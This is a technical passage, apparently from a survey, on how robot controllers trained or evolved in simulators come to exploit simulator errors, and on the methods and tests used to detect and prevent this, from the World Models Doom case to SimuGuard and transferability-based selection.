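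Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so errors can accumulate. The usual training method hides this problem by always giving the network the true previous state. Li and colleagues trained their network on its own predictions, eight steps at a time. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) compared the two methods on recordings that the networks hadn't seen. After 368 steps, the usual method had 5.9 times the error of the other. The usual method was slightly more accurate one step ahead, so a one-step test would have been misleading.

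### Why the errors invite exploitation

Training reduces the simulator's average error over the recorded situations, but the search for a controller isn't limited to those situations. Suppose the robot in the recordings walks at up to 1 m/s and always goes faster when it pushes harder. The network may extend that trend to 3 m/s, where a real robot would slip. A search that rewards speed will then favour controllers that reach 3 m/s in the simulator. Errors that lower a controller's score matter less, because the search moves on to other controllers.

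*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a theorem. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two controllers, A and B, that it ranks the wrong way round:

*J*<sub>real</sub>(A) > *J*<sub>real</sub>(B), but *J*<sub>sim</sub>(B) > *J*<sub>sim</sub>(A).

If controllers can vary continuously, such a pair always exists unless the simulator ranks every controller exactly as reality does. (The theorem leaves out the trivial case where all controllers score the same.) Looking only at nearly optimal controllers doesn't help, because the simulator will rank some of those in the wrong order too.

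This sounds worse than it may be, since the theorem counts even a tiny reversal. A second result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states in any situation. If the controller's effective horizon is *H* steps, meaning 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, the bound can be rearranged to show that the two rankings can't both be wrong by more than

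ε = *H*(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, ε is about 0.8 out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of a possible 100. Long imagined runs are therefore risky, although these are worst cases and the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. For a network trained on recordings, δ may be close to 1 in situations missing from those recordings, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

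Short runs seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On the task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual scores were close, which suggests little exploitation. The paper makes this comparison for only that task.

### The monsters that never fired

The best-known exploit of a learned simulator comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which recorded 10,000 plays of a level of the video game Doom by a player that acted at random. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

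One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The controller was much smaller, with 1,088 parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm tuned them entirely inside the game these networks simulated.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller's inputs also included the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the controller as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

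To counter this exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable. Their network produces a weighted mixture of possible next states, and the program draws one at random. Raising a setting called the temperature, τ, before the draw evens out the odds and adds more random variation, while lowering it favours the most likely outcome even more.

Suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of starting to fire. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance of firing falls to about 1%, and at τ = 0.1 it is less than one in a billion. At τ = 1.15, it rises to 13%.

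Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature τ | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had nearly perfect imagined scores but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. At τ = 0.1, though, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so dodging gave no advantage during selection. The table's most dramatic row therefore isn't the best example of exploitation, because the high imagined score came from a broken simulator rather than a trick the controller found.

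Randomness makes the network harder to exploit because a controller can no longer steer it through one exact sequence of states. Researchers add noise to hand-written simulators for similar reasons. Too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn, as the drop at τ = 1.30 shows. Choosing the temperature also depended on testing in the real game, since going by the imagined scores alone would have meant picking τ = 0.1, which gave the worst controller.

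### A recording without a fall

Learned simulators have since moved from games to robots. Li and colleagues ran controllers from their learned simulator on a real ANYmal D and on a humanoid robot. Singh's audit, from November 2026, examines what can go wrong with the same method when the simulator learns from a recording that is small and too clean. Singh worked without a GPU, mostly on a 2017 laptop, and started from the code, one trained network and one recording that Li and colleagues had released.

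The recording has 10,000 rows, covering 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground in a conventional simulator. The robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground in only one row. Singh trained new single-network simulators on this recording and used reinforcement learning to train three controllers, each in a different one of these simulators. For the final test, Singh built a model of the robot in MuJoCo. The original paper's controller walked well in this model, falling in 1 of 80 episodes.

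In imagination, the three new controllers scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, better than the 2.07 of a controller that Singh trained in the released network. In MuJoCo, all three fell in every one of their 80 episodes, while the controller from the released network fell in 10%.

At most 0.2% of 512 episodes generated by the rebuilt simulators, or about one episode, ended in a fall. The part of the simulator that predicts the end of an episode had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. A controller could therefore move in ways that would topple a real robot and keep collecting reward.

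The controllers had also moved well outside the conditions in the recorded data. In simulation, their states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from that data than those of the original authors' controller. The ratio was 1.9 for the controller from the released network.

None of this shows that the original system fails. Li and colleagues report training on 6 million recorded steps, and Singh's simulators had about 0.13% as many. Singh also lists the rebuilt simulators' lack of an uncertainty penalty as an avoidable flaw. The tests used a hand-built physics model instead of a real robot. However, a mismatch in the physics is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other controllers could walk in that model.

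### Penalising uncertainty

A common remedy is to keep the controller away from situations the simulator hasn't learned to predict. These are usually identified with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks' predictions tend to agree near the recorded data, which all of them were trained to match, and to differ further away.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave their simulator five output sections and subtracted the disagreement between them, *u*, from the reward *r* at every step:

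*r*<sub>new</sub> = *r* − λ*u*.

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 0.5 or below, controllers earned high rewards in the learned simulator but often collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2.0 or above, they mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1.0 produced a robot that walked.

The method also worked on the real ANYmal D, using about an hour of data from the robot. That data contained no falls either. Li and colleagues attribute the success partly to the data's narrow range, because the simulator only had to predict good walking accurately and the penalty kept the controller within that range. So a recording without failures can be enough, as long as the robot doesn't need to do anything very different from what it did in the recording.

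However, disagreement is a poor measure of an error's size. In the released network, Singh found that disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68% should. Correcting this would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single value of λ can suit the whole run. One reason disagreement understates the error is that the five sections share most of their network, with about 89% of each member's parameters identical to the others', so they can easily be wrong together.

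The penalty can also create its own loophole. Singh later trained a five-section simulator on far more data, and its sections disagreed more than those of the released network. With the same λ, the penalty for walking outweighed the reward. Over 2,000 training updates, the controller learned to end imagined episodes after one step, down from 228. The fault here lies mainly in the measure, since stopping was the best way to avoid further penalties.

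### Fresh data and recorded failures

Another remedy is to correct the simulator in the situations the controller reaches. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this for harder tasks, and the first system by Li and colleagues does it. The current controller runs in the real environment, the network learns from the new recordings, the controller trains in the improved simulator, and the cycle repeats. If a controller has learned to rely on an effect that exists only in the simulator, the next real trial records what really happens.

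But the robot has to try the exploit for real, and may fall over. Each round also corrects only the simulator's errors that the current controller has reached. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) combines this approach with caution. It chooses real trials that will improve the simulator, and accounts for uncertainty in the final controller.

Singh tried recording failures in advance, with discouraging results. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, a quarter of them from 22 earlier controllers, many of which fell often. Others came from random or very noisy movement. Controllers trained in the simulator learned from this data didn't walk. Training the simulator for twice as long made it more accurate than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the original authors' controller still fell in 39% of episodes run inside it.

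Singh found two mistakes in the training that make this an unfair test of recorded failures. The program gave too little weight to some important measurements, such as body tilt, and the network was trained on at most about a fifth of the data.

Singh's next experiment avoided those mistakes by starting from the released network and training it a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 altered copies became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause failure. Evidently, a network that predicts recorded movements more accurately isn't always better for training a controller. Running the original authors' controller inside each copy was a much better guide to which copies would work, though Singh warns that this may only measure how far a copy has moved from the released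 network.

People can also supply some of the missing information, without a robot having to fall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing someone two simulated runs and asking which looks more physically realistic. A person asked which run is *better* might choose one that reaches its goal by passing through a wall. The method selects runs from situations where an ensemble's predictions differ, then adjusts the simulator to make the run the person chose more probable.

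In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. But a program that knew the true rules gave the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. It also took about a million answers to train a simulator from scratch to match, or in some puzzles beat, a network trained on 1,000 recorded steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations, so a slightly excessive push from the floor would probably go unnoticed.

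### Training against a controller that seeks errors

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average prediction error is the wrong target. A simulator could be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event that a controller learns to repeat. They propose choosing the simulator *M̂* that does best against the worst controller π:

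min<sub>*M̂*</sub> max<sub>π</sub> |*V*<sub>π</sub>(*M*) − *V*<sub>π</sub>(*M̂*)|.

Here *M* is the real world and *V*<sub>π</sub> is the controller's expected total reward, or score. For any simulator, the inner part finds the controller whose real and simulated scores differ most. The outer part picks the simulator for which this largest difference is smallest. The simulator can be wrong about details that don't affect any controller's score, such as static on a television in the background.

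Nobody can test every controller, so Dann and colleagues train one to find the simulator's errors. It acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the distance between the simulator's prediction and what happens. They then use the new recordings to improve the simulator, and the controller searches for the remaining errors.

They prove that this search is relevant to the original goal. Let *E* be the largest total error, discounted over time, that any controller can collect. Then

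largest score difference ≤ γ*LE*,

where *L* measures how sharply a controller's imagined future score can change when its state changes slightly. If the worst controller meets an average error of 0.01 per step and γ is 0.99, *E* is 1. With *L* = 2, no controller's imagined score can be wrong by more than about 2.

A small *E* guarantees that scores are nearly right, but a large *E* may come from errors that barely affect any score. The guarantee also depends on measuring *E* with the best possible error-seeking controller, because a training run that gets stuck will underestimate it. For legged robots, *L* could be very large, especially when their motion is chaotic.

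Two further theorems concern the training loop. One limits the score difference for the average of all the simulators produced during training, but it assumes that the data cover every situation the controllers might reach. Specifically, the share of time any controller spends in a situation can be at most κ times that situation's share of the data, and the limit on the score difference grows in proportion to κ. If some controller falls and the data contain no falls, no finite κ meets this condition, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The loop is meant to provide this coverage, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

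The other theorem shows that in a version of the contest, the averaged choices of both sides approach an equilibrium if both use learning methods that do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed choice. Ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

In five simulated environments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits. For a pendulum, the average error over all situations rose because the network lost some accuracy elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favors the method, since it could collect new data from the difficult regions, while the method it was compared with had only the original recordings, which contained few examples from those regions.

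In a second, fairer comparison, both methods could take a million steps in the true environment, after which a new controller trained only in the learned simulator. The new controllers came close to the best possible scores on all four tasks when the data was collected by seeking errors, but failed on three when it came from a controller that sought only reward.

The "real" environment in all these tests was itself a simulation, so falls did no damage, and in the first comparison the program could start from any state. A physical robot whose controller is rewarded for finding prediction errors would probably spend much of its time falling over.

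## Tests that reveal an exploit

In March 2026, a supervisor in Japan received a graph from a student who was evolving soft robots. The best score in each generation started low, rose and then levelled off, as it should when an evolutionary algorithm is working well. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video. It showed a robot using a bug in the physics simulator to fly away, according to the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026).

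A graph of the score can't show whether a controller has learned to walk or to exploit a bug, because both raise the score. To tell them apart, someone has to measure something else or change the conditions of the trial. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort.

### Watching the behaviour

Watching the winning controller run takes a few minutes and reveals the crudest exploits. It also helps to log measurements such as the top speed of each body part and how far parts sink into the ground or into each other.

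Researchers can automate some of these checks and run them before the trial. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) describes a validity test that rejects bodies that are likely to make the simulation unstable and bodies whose parts overlap at the first time step.

A gait's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it exploits the simulator. A bizarre gait may be valid, like the six-legged robot's elbow walking, while an ordinary-looking one may gain a little energy from simulation errors at every step. Video can also miss brief errors, because at 25 frames a second the frames are 40 ms apart, and a false contact can last only one 4 ms time step.

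### Balancing the energy

On a fixed floor, a creature's motors or muscles are its only source of new energy. Over any part of a trial,

energy gained = work done by motors − energy lost to friction, drag and impacts.

The energy on the left includes kinetic energy, gravitational potential energy and the energy stored in any stretched springs. To find the motors' work, the program multiplies each motor's torque by the joint's speed and the length of the time step, then adds up the results. Losses can't be negative, so the creature can't gain more energy than its motors supply. If its energy rises by 12 J while its motors do 5 J of work, at least 7 J came from an error.

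This simple check can miss an exploit in steady movement. Suppose that in each stroke a swimmer's motors supply 10 J, a numerical error supplies another 5 J, and drag removes 15 J. The swimmer ends each stroke with the energy it started with, so the check detects nothing. The extra 5 J shows up only if the program also adds up the losses.

The timing of an energy surplus helps to identify its cause. If contact with a fixed floor adds energy, the contact model is probably at fault. If the surplus builds up while no bodies are in contact, the likely cause is the integrator.

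Every simulator has some ordinary energy error, and an exploit smaller than that error is hard to detect. One way to measure the error is to track a body's energy after its motors are turned off. *Dojo* (2022), which presents a physics engine of that name, describes applying random motor forces for one second and then tracking the energy for 100 seconds. The energy drifted in every scenario in the MuJoCo simulator, but in Dojo it only oscillated slightly, and smaller time steps reduced the oscillations.

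A simulator's ordinary numerical error can hide a fault in its physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, tested whether energy measurements could reveal a wrong mass or length in the acrobot, a two-part pendulum. At the simulator's standard time step of 0.2 seconds, the energy drifted by about 0.36%, enough to mask a 30% error in mass or length. At 0.05 seconds, the same test could detect an error of 0.1%. Their method doesn't cover walking robots with many contacts.

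Contacts and joints also make energy checks harder to interpret, because some engines correct position errors with artificial forces. Legged Robotics, in notes on a comparison of physics engines, warns that these corrections stop a system from conserving energy or momentum. An ordinary walker might therefore gain a little energy too, so a small surplus points to an exploit only if the controller's score depends on it.

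### Halving the time step

A controller that relies on integration errors or late collision detection should lose much of its advantage at half the time step, while a sound gait should keep roughly the same speed.

The exact paths will probably differ anyway, especially if the motion is chaotic, so it's better to compare average scores over many starts. Erez, Tassa and Todorov used another solution in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* in 2015. They simulated each system with a step of 1/64 ms, then restarted it from points along that path with larger steps. They measured the error only over short stretches, so chaos didn't have time to dominate it.

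When a test halves the simulator's time step, the controller should still give commands at its original rate. If it normally gives one command per step, each command should last for two of the shorter steps. Otherwise the test changes the controller's timing as well as the physics.

A score that depends on the time step isn't always due to an exploit, because a coarse step can also spoil good behaviour. Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, simulated a robot hand holding an object while its arm swung around. They looked for the longest time step at which each engine kept the object in the hand:

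| Engine | Longest step that kept the grip (ms) |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 |
| PhysX | 2 |
| ODE | 0.25 |
| Bullet | 0.03 |

All four engines predicted a secure grip when the time step was small enough. The direction of the change matters because an exploit based on integration errors gets weaker as the step shrinks, while this grip improves.

Halving the time step won't expose every error. If an engine falsely detects an overlap between bodies and removes it within one step, halving the step makes it push them apart twice as fast.

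### Changing the integrator or the engine

Many simulators offer more than one integrator, so switching is often easy. If a swimmer slows down sharply under a more accurate integrator, its speed probably came from integration errors. The test is less informative for walkers, because they make contact with the ground. Erez and colleagues found that MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator was far more accurate than its Euler integrator for smooth motion, but lost that advantage once there were contacts.

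Changing the whole engine takes more work but also replaces the collision code and contact model. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robot controllers to copy recorded human movements, then tested them in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. Training in three other simulators at once raised the success rate in MuJoCo by 52.8% compared with training in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim alone. The controllers trained only in Isaac Sim presumably relied on some of its peculiarities.

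Some controllers depend less on their engine. *UniLab* (2026) reports moving controllers between two engines in both directions, with 100 trials for each combination. Walking, dancing and a flip off a wall kept a 100% success rate, and only a shuttle run did noticeably worse.

A controller may fail in the new engine because the two simulators' settings don't match. Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, by default sets rotor inertia (the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed) to zero. *SKooP* (2026) reports that the same setting causes failure in MuJoCo, but that none of its reported tests failed with a small positive value.

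The new engine has errors too. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while in MuJoCo its feet slid slowly even when it stood still. Adjusting MuJoCo's friction settings reduced the sliding and gave lower errors, but only by giving the feet an unrealistic amount of grip.

Disagreement between simulators therefore needs an explanation before anyone calls it an exploit. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, Juhasz and Pfister (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, write 16 navigation controllers for a four-legged robot. The robot had to make four trips through a maze in three minutes, and a door on the shortest route closed after the second trip. The simpler simulator treated the robot as a disc that moved exactly as commanded, while Isaac Sim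 simulated the legs and their contact with the floor.

Six controllers passed in only one of the two simulators, four in the simple simulator and two in Isaac Sim. No search had selected these controllers for their scores, so there was no selection pressure toward exploits. Juhasz and Pfister suggest that some controllers performed badly when the robot didn't move exactly as commanded. Chance may also have contributed to the differences, since each controller had only one trial in Isaac Sim.

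Chaos can make two versions of the same simulator appear to have different physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases and found no evidence that the physics had changed. But for some pairs, simulations of a double pendulum balanced on a cart ended far apart. Their first steps differed by at most 2.2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, a rounding error, and the difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps. Comparing only the end of the run would have suggested a major change in the physics.

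Researchers can also test an engine without a controller. *PHYFU* (2023) describes an automatic search for inputs that make physics engines give incorrect results. The search found over a thousand such inputs in scenes with balls in the Brax and Taichi engines. This method can reveal bugs before evolution does, but it doesn't show whether a particular winning controller uses them.

### Changing the start, the timing and the ground

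Repeating the trial from slightly different starting states shows whether a score was lucky, but an exploit that works from every starting state can easily pass this test. Some of a score's sensitivity to the starting state may come from the engine itself, which is why *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares four engines on whether small changes at the start lead to predictable changes in the outcome.

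Another easy test is to add a short delay between the controller's command and the robot's response. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two controllers for a four-legged robot. One handled harder terrain than the other in simulation but performed worse on the real robot. It spent about a quarter of its time with all four feet off the ground, while the other always kept at least one foot down.

Neither controller was trained with delays. Adding a 20 ms delay raised the bouncier controller's typical speed error from 0.17 to 0.47, but the steadier one's only from 0.19 to 0.26. The bouncier gait had little margin for bad timing, which the simulation could reveal only with the delay added because the original test conditions were too narrow. This doesn't mean the gait exploited a simulator error.

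Changing the friction or the ground reveals controllers fitted to a single surface. Rough ground slows most walkers, so the fair comparison is with a controller that evolved on varied ground, as in Sanders's worm experiment. This test can miss simulator exploits because every new terrain uses the same integrator and contact model. A creature that gets a false push from flat ground may get one from hills too.

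### Searching for the worst disturbance

Random changes can miss a rare but serious weakness. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make a simulated four-legged robot fall. At every moment the attacker could push the robot with up to 100 N in each horizontal direction, and it lost points for as long as the robot stayed up.

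Four standard push tests never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the trained attacker, using the same force limit, made it fall every time. One of the standard tests applied a constant push, two changed the push every two seconds, and one gave a single short shove.

People didn't do much better than the standard tests. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same controller with joysticks, which let them push the robot and alter its steering commands. Each had five minutes, and only three made the robot fall. The fastest took an average of 4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for an attacker trained under similar restrictions.

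Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win a robotics competition held underground. This attacker could change the speed commands and add small errors to the robot's orientation reading. The robot fell in both simulation and reality when these errors could reach 3°, but stayed up in both when they were limited to 2°.

The real-world check matters because an attacker trained in simulation can exploit simulator errors too, so its attack might work only there. Here the weakness was real, and the attack was fairly realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3° even on flat indoor ground.

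A controller can survive an attack and still have weaknesses, so survival is weaker evidence than a fall. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues allowed sideways pushes in only one direction and retrained the controller to withstand them. A new attacker then made it fall by pushing from the other side. The attacker also needs a suitable goal, because an attacker that tried only to lower the controller's reward never made the robot fall.

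### Reading the results together

No single test separates all the mechanisms.

| Test | What to measure | What a result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the behaviour | Video, top speeds, depth of overlaps | Flight or exploding bodies suggest an exploit; a falling tower suggests a bad measure | Odd gaits can be valid, and small energy gains are invisible |
| Balance the energy | Motor work, energy gained and losses | A surplus during contact suggests the contact model; one without contact suggests the integrator | Ordinary drift can hide a surplus or look like one |
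| Halve the time step | Average score at full, half and quarter steps | A sharp fall suggests integration errors or late collision detection | Some collision bugs don't shrink with the step |
| Change the integrator or engine | Average score with matched settings | A sharp fall suggests reliance on one engine's errors | Settings may differ, or both engines may share an error |
| Change the start | Average score and spread | An unusually good original start suggests luck | A steady exploit passes |
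| Change friction and ground | Average score on each surface | A sharp fall suggests fitting to one surface | A simulator exploit may work on every surface |
| Search for the worst disturbance | Smallest disturbance that causes a fall | A fall after a small one suggests a thin safety margin | The attacker may exploit the simulator, or miss a weakness |

Nearly all of these tests can fail to reveal a bad fitness measure. They would not have revealed the problem with Sims's falling towers, because someone had to watch the towers and notice that they weren't walking.

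An example with invented results for two gaits shows why it helps to combine tests. Both gaits have the same original speed, and each result is an average over many slightly different starts.

| Trial (invented figures) | Gait A (m/s) | Gait B (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the time step | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| A quarter of the time step | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| New terrain, original time step | 1.90 | 0.60 |

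A researcher who tested only on new terrain would choose gait A, which seems much more robust. But most of its speed disappears with the smaller time steps. If the false part of the speed shrinks with the square of the step, the speed without it is

(4 × speed at half step − speed at full step) / 3 = (4 × 0.88 − 2.00) / 3 ≈ 0.5 m/s.

Applying the same formula to the half and quarter steps also gives about 0.5 m/s, which supports the assumption. About three quarters of gait A's speed therefore seems to come from the simulator. An energy balance could show whether the contact model or the integrator is the source.

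Gait B barely changes with the time step, so its speed on flat ground probably doesn't come from integration errors. It needs to evolve on more varied ground. A smaller time step would slow its trials without fixing the problem. Neither result proves that a gait would work on a real robot, which would require trials on the robot itself.

### When the simulator spoils good behaviour

Simulator errors can also make a good controller fail, which is the opposite of an exploit. An evolutionary algorithm could then discard good candidates without anyone noticing.

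In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented SimuGuard, a tool that looks for these errors in tests of robot arms. The controllers they examined were trained neural networks rather than evolved ones. In one case, the controller placed a can correctly in a basket, but the can shot out at 22 m/s and the test recorded a failure.

SimuGuard works in three stages:

1. It records the motor commands, the contacts and every object's position and speed at each physics step. It flags objects that start moving at a contact faster than the robot's touch or gravity can explain.
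2. It replays the trial by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded commands from the beginning. The replay has to match the recording exactly.
3. It runs the recorded commands again with one simulation setting changed, usually from 0.1 seconds before the suspicious movement. Everything before that point stays identical, so any difference in the result comes from the change.

Most of the errors occurred in five tasks that involved putting objects into thin-walled containers. One controller, LingBot-VA, failed 44 times in these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained a flagged movement. In its 45 other tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one. The test's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though they used the exact position of every object.

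A flagged movement didn't always decide the result. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures with a limit on how fast PhysX could separate the ejected object from its container, 21 became successes. Under the same limit, 10 of 19 successful trials with flagged movements became failures, partly because a can that is ejected sometimes lands back in the basket. Overall, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The limit changed none of the results in 133 control trials without flagged movements.

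They traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. To find the distance between two shapes, the engine works with triangles, and it rejects any triangle that seems too thin to use. For a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c*, measured in metres, it does this when

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2<sup>−23</sup>.

The quantity inside the bars is twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. The small pieces of a thin basket wall can produce such triangles. When they do, the calculation stops too early and returns the wrong points. In the can task, PhysX typically computed an overlap of 21.5 mm between pieces that were really about 15 mm apart, then removed this overlap in one 4 ms step.

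PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2<sup>−46</sup>. When Zhou and colleagues recalculated 20 false contacts with it, all 20 disappeared, while four real contacts kept their correct depth. They then ran new trials of the five tasks with the new threshold in the simulator. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, up from 89, and the number of trials with flagged movements fell from 12 to none. LingBot-VA's success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

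Finding the cause allowed a better repair than limiting the separation speed. With that limit on throughout every trial, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%, probably because the limit also affected contacts that had been working properly.

A person still has to check SimuGuard's flags. In the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged movements to be physically implausible. But on two other sets of robot tests, only 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were real errors.

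## Selecting controllers that transfer to the real robot

The tests in the previous section sort controllers after a search has finished. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux instead ran a few trials on a real robot during the search, to steer it away from gaits that the simulator models inaccurately. *Crossing the Reality Gap* describes their method and an unusually thorough study of one small robot.

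### Two maps of one robot

This was the eight-motor quadruped whose best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the robot. Every motor followed the same one-second rhythm:

angle = 75° × (±*p*₁ − *p*₂ sin(2π*t* − φ)).

The search could change only *p*₁, which set the robot's posture, and *p*₂, which set how far the joints swung. The sign depended on the leg, and φ put the lower joints a quarter of a cycle behind the upper ones.

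With only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 ten-second trials on the robot, about 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator.

The simulated map had four main peaks. The real map was noisier but seemed to have only one important peak, which partly overlapped one of the simulated ones. A search that climbed another simulated peak, in a corner of the map, would find gaits that were excellent in simulation but made the real robot walk very badly.

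The controllers that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the real robot walked about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and their simulated and real movements looked alike. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a decent walk. The search failed because the simulated score didn't distinguish these gaits from the ones that worked only in simulation.

### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

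The transferability approach assumes that a simulator is accurate for some gaits and not for others, and tries to learn which. On the quadruped it worked like this:

1. The algorithm evolved 40 controllers in simulation and recorded three things about each gait: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the direction it faced at the end.
2. Every 20 generations, the team ran one controller on the robot, choosing the one that differed most from the rest of the population.
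3. They measured the disparity between the real and simulated runs by adding up the squared distances between the two paths, point by point.
4. A simple model used these measurements to predict the disparity of every other gait from its three recorded features.
5. The algorithm selected controllers for both a long simulated distance and a low predicted disparity.
6. After 200 generations, the team took the controller with the longest simulated distance among those that passed a chosen limit on predicted disparity.

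The model in step 4 was a weighted average, in which similar gaits count for more. In its usual form, if the tested gaits have disparities *D*<sub>*i*</sub> and lie at distances *d*<sub>*i*</sub> from the new gait, the prediction is

*D̂* = Σ(*D*<sub>*i*</sub>/*d*<sub>*i*</sub>²) / Σ(1/*d*<sub>*i*</sub>²).

Suppose one tested gait at distance 1 had a disparity of 0.1 and another at distance 3 had a disparity of 0.9. The predicted disparity is then 0.18, close to the value for the more similar gait.

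Step 5 has two goals that can conflict. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose gait A covers 1,400 mm with a disparity of 8, B covers 1,100 mm with a disparity of 2, and C covers 1,000 mm with a disparity of 3. B dominates C, but A and B are both on the front because A goes farther and B has a lower disparity. The search can keep both while it gathers more evidence about A.

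Disparity is often easier to predict than the real distance because it has simpler signs. For instance, many simulated robots leap unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height would catch them. A model of the real distance would have to learn from about ten trials how joints, legs and floor interact.

### Results from about ten real trials

The team compared the approach with four other ways of using the simulator, the robot or both.

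| Method | Use of the robot during the search | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | None | Large reality gap |
| Simulation, then local search | 10 steps of adjustment | Better than simulation only, but far behind the transferability approach |
| Evolution on the robot | 20 trials | About as good as modelling the real distance |
| Model of the real distance | About 10 trials | Better than simulation only |
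| Transferability approach | About 10 trials | Longest distance |

Controllers from the transferability approach also covered almost the same distance in simulation as in reality. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that the difference was less than 10% for the approach's high-performing gaits, compared with more than 100% for the best controller from simulation alone. Ten trials of ten seconds add up to less than two minutes of walking, although setting up each trial takes longer.

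The team acknowledges that this was an easy problem, with two parameters and many good gaits. Ten trials would provide much less information about a neural network with hundreds of adjustable weights.

The team also got similar results with a small wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) extends the method to a collection of walking controllers. According to Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, a six-legged robot needed only a few short physical experiments to build a collection that could take it anywhere within reach.

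The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues used a related method to recover from damage. It searched its collection of simulated gaits by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the result of each real trial to choose the next. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that it found a good gait for every kind of damage tested, in only about a dozen trials. This method also looks for gaits that work both in simulation and on the real robot, but it doesn't model the disparity between them separately.

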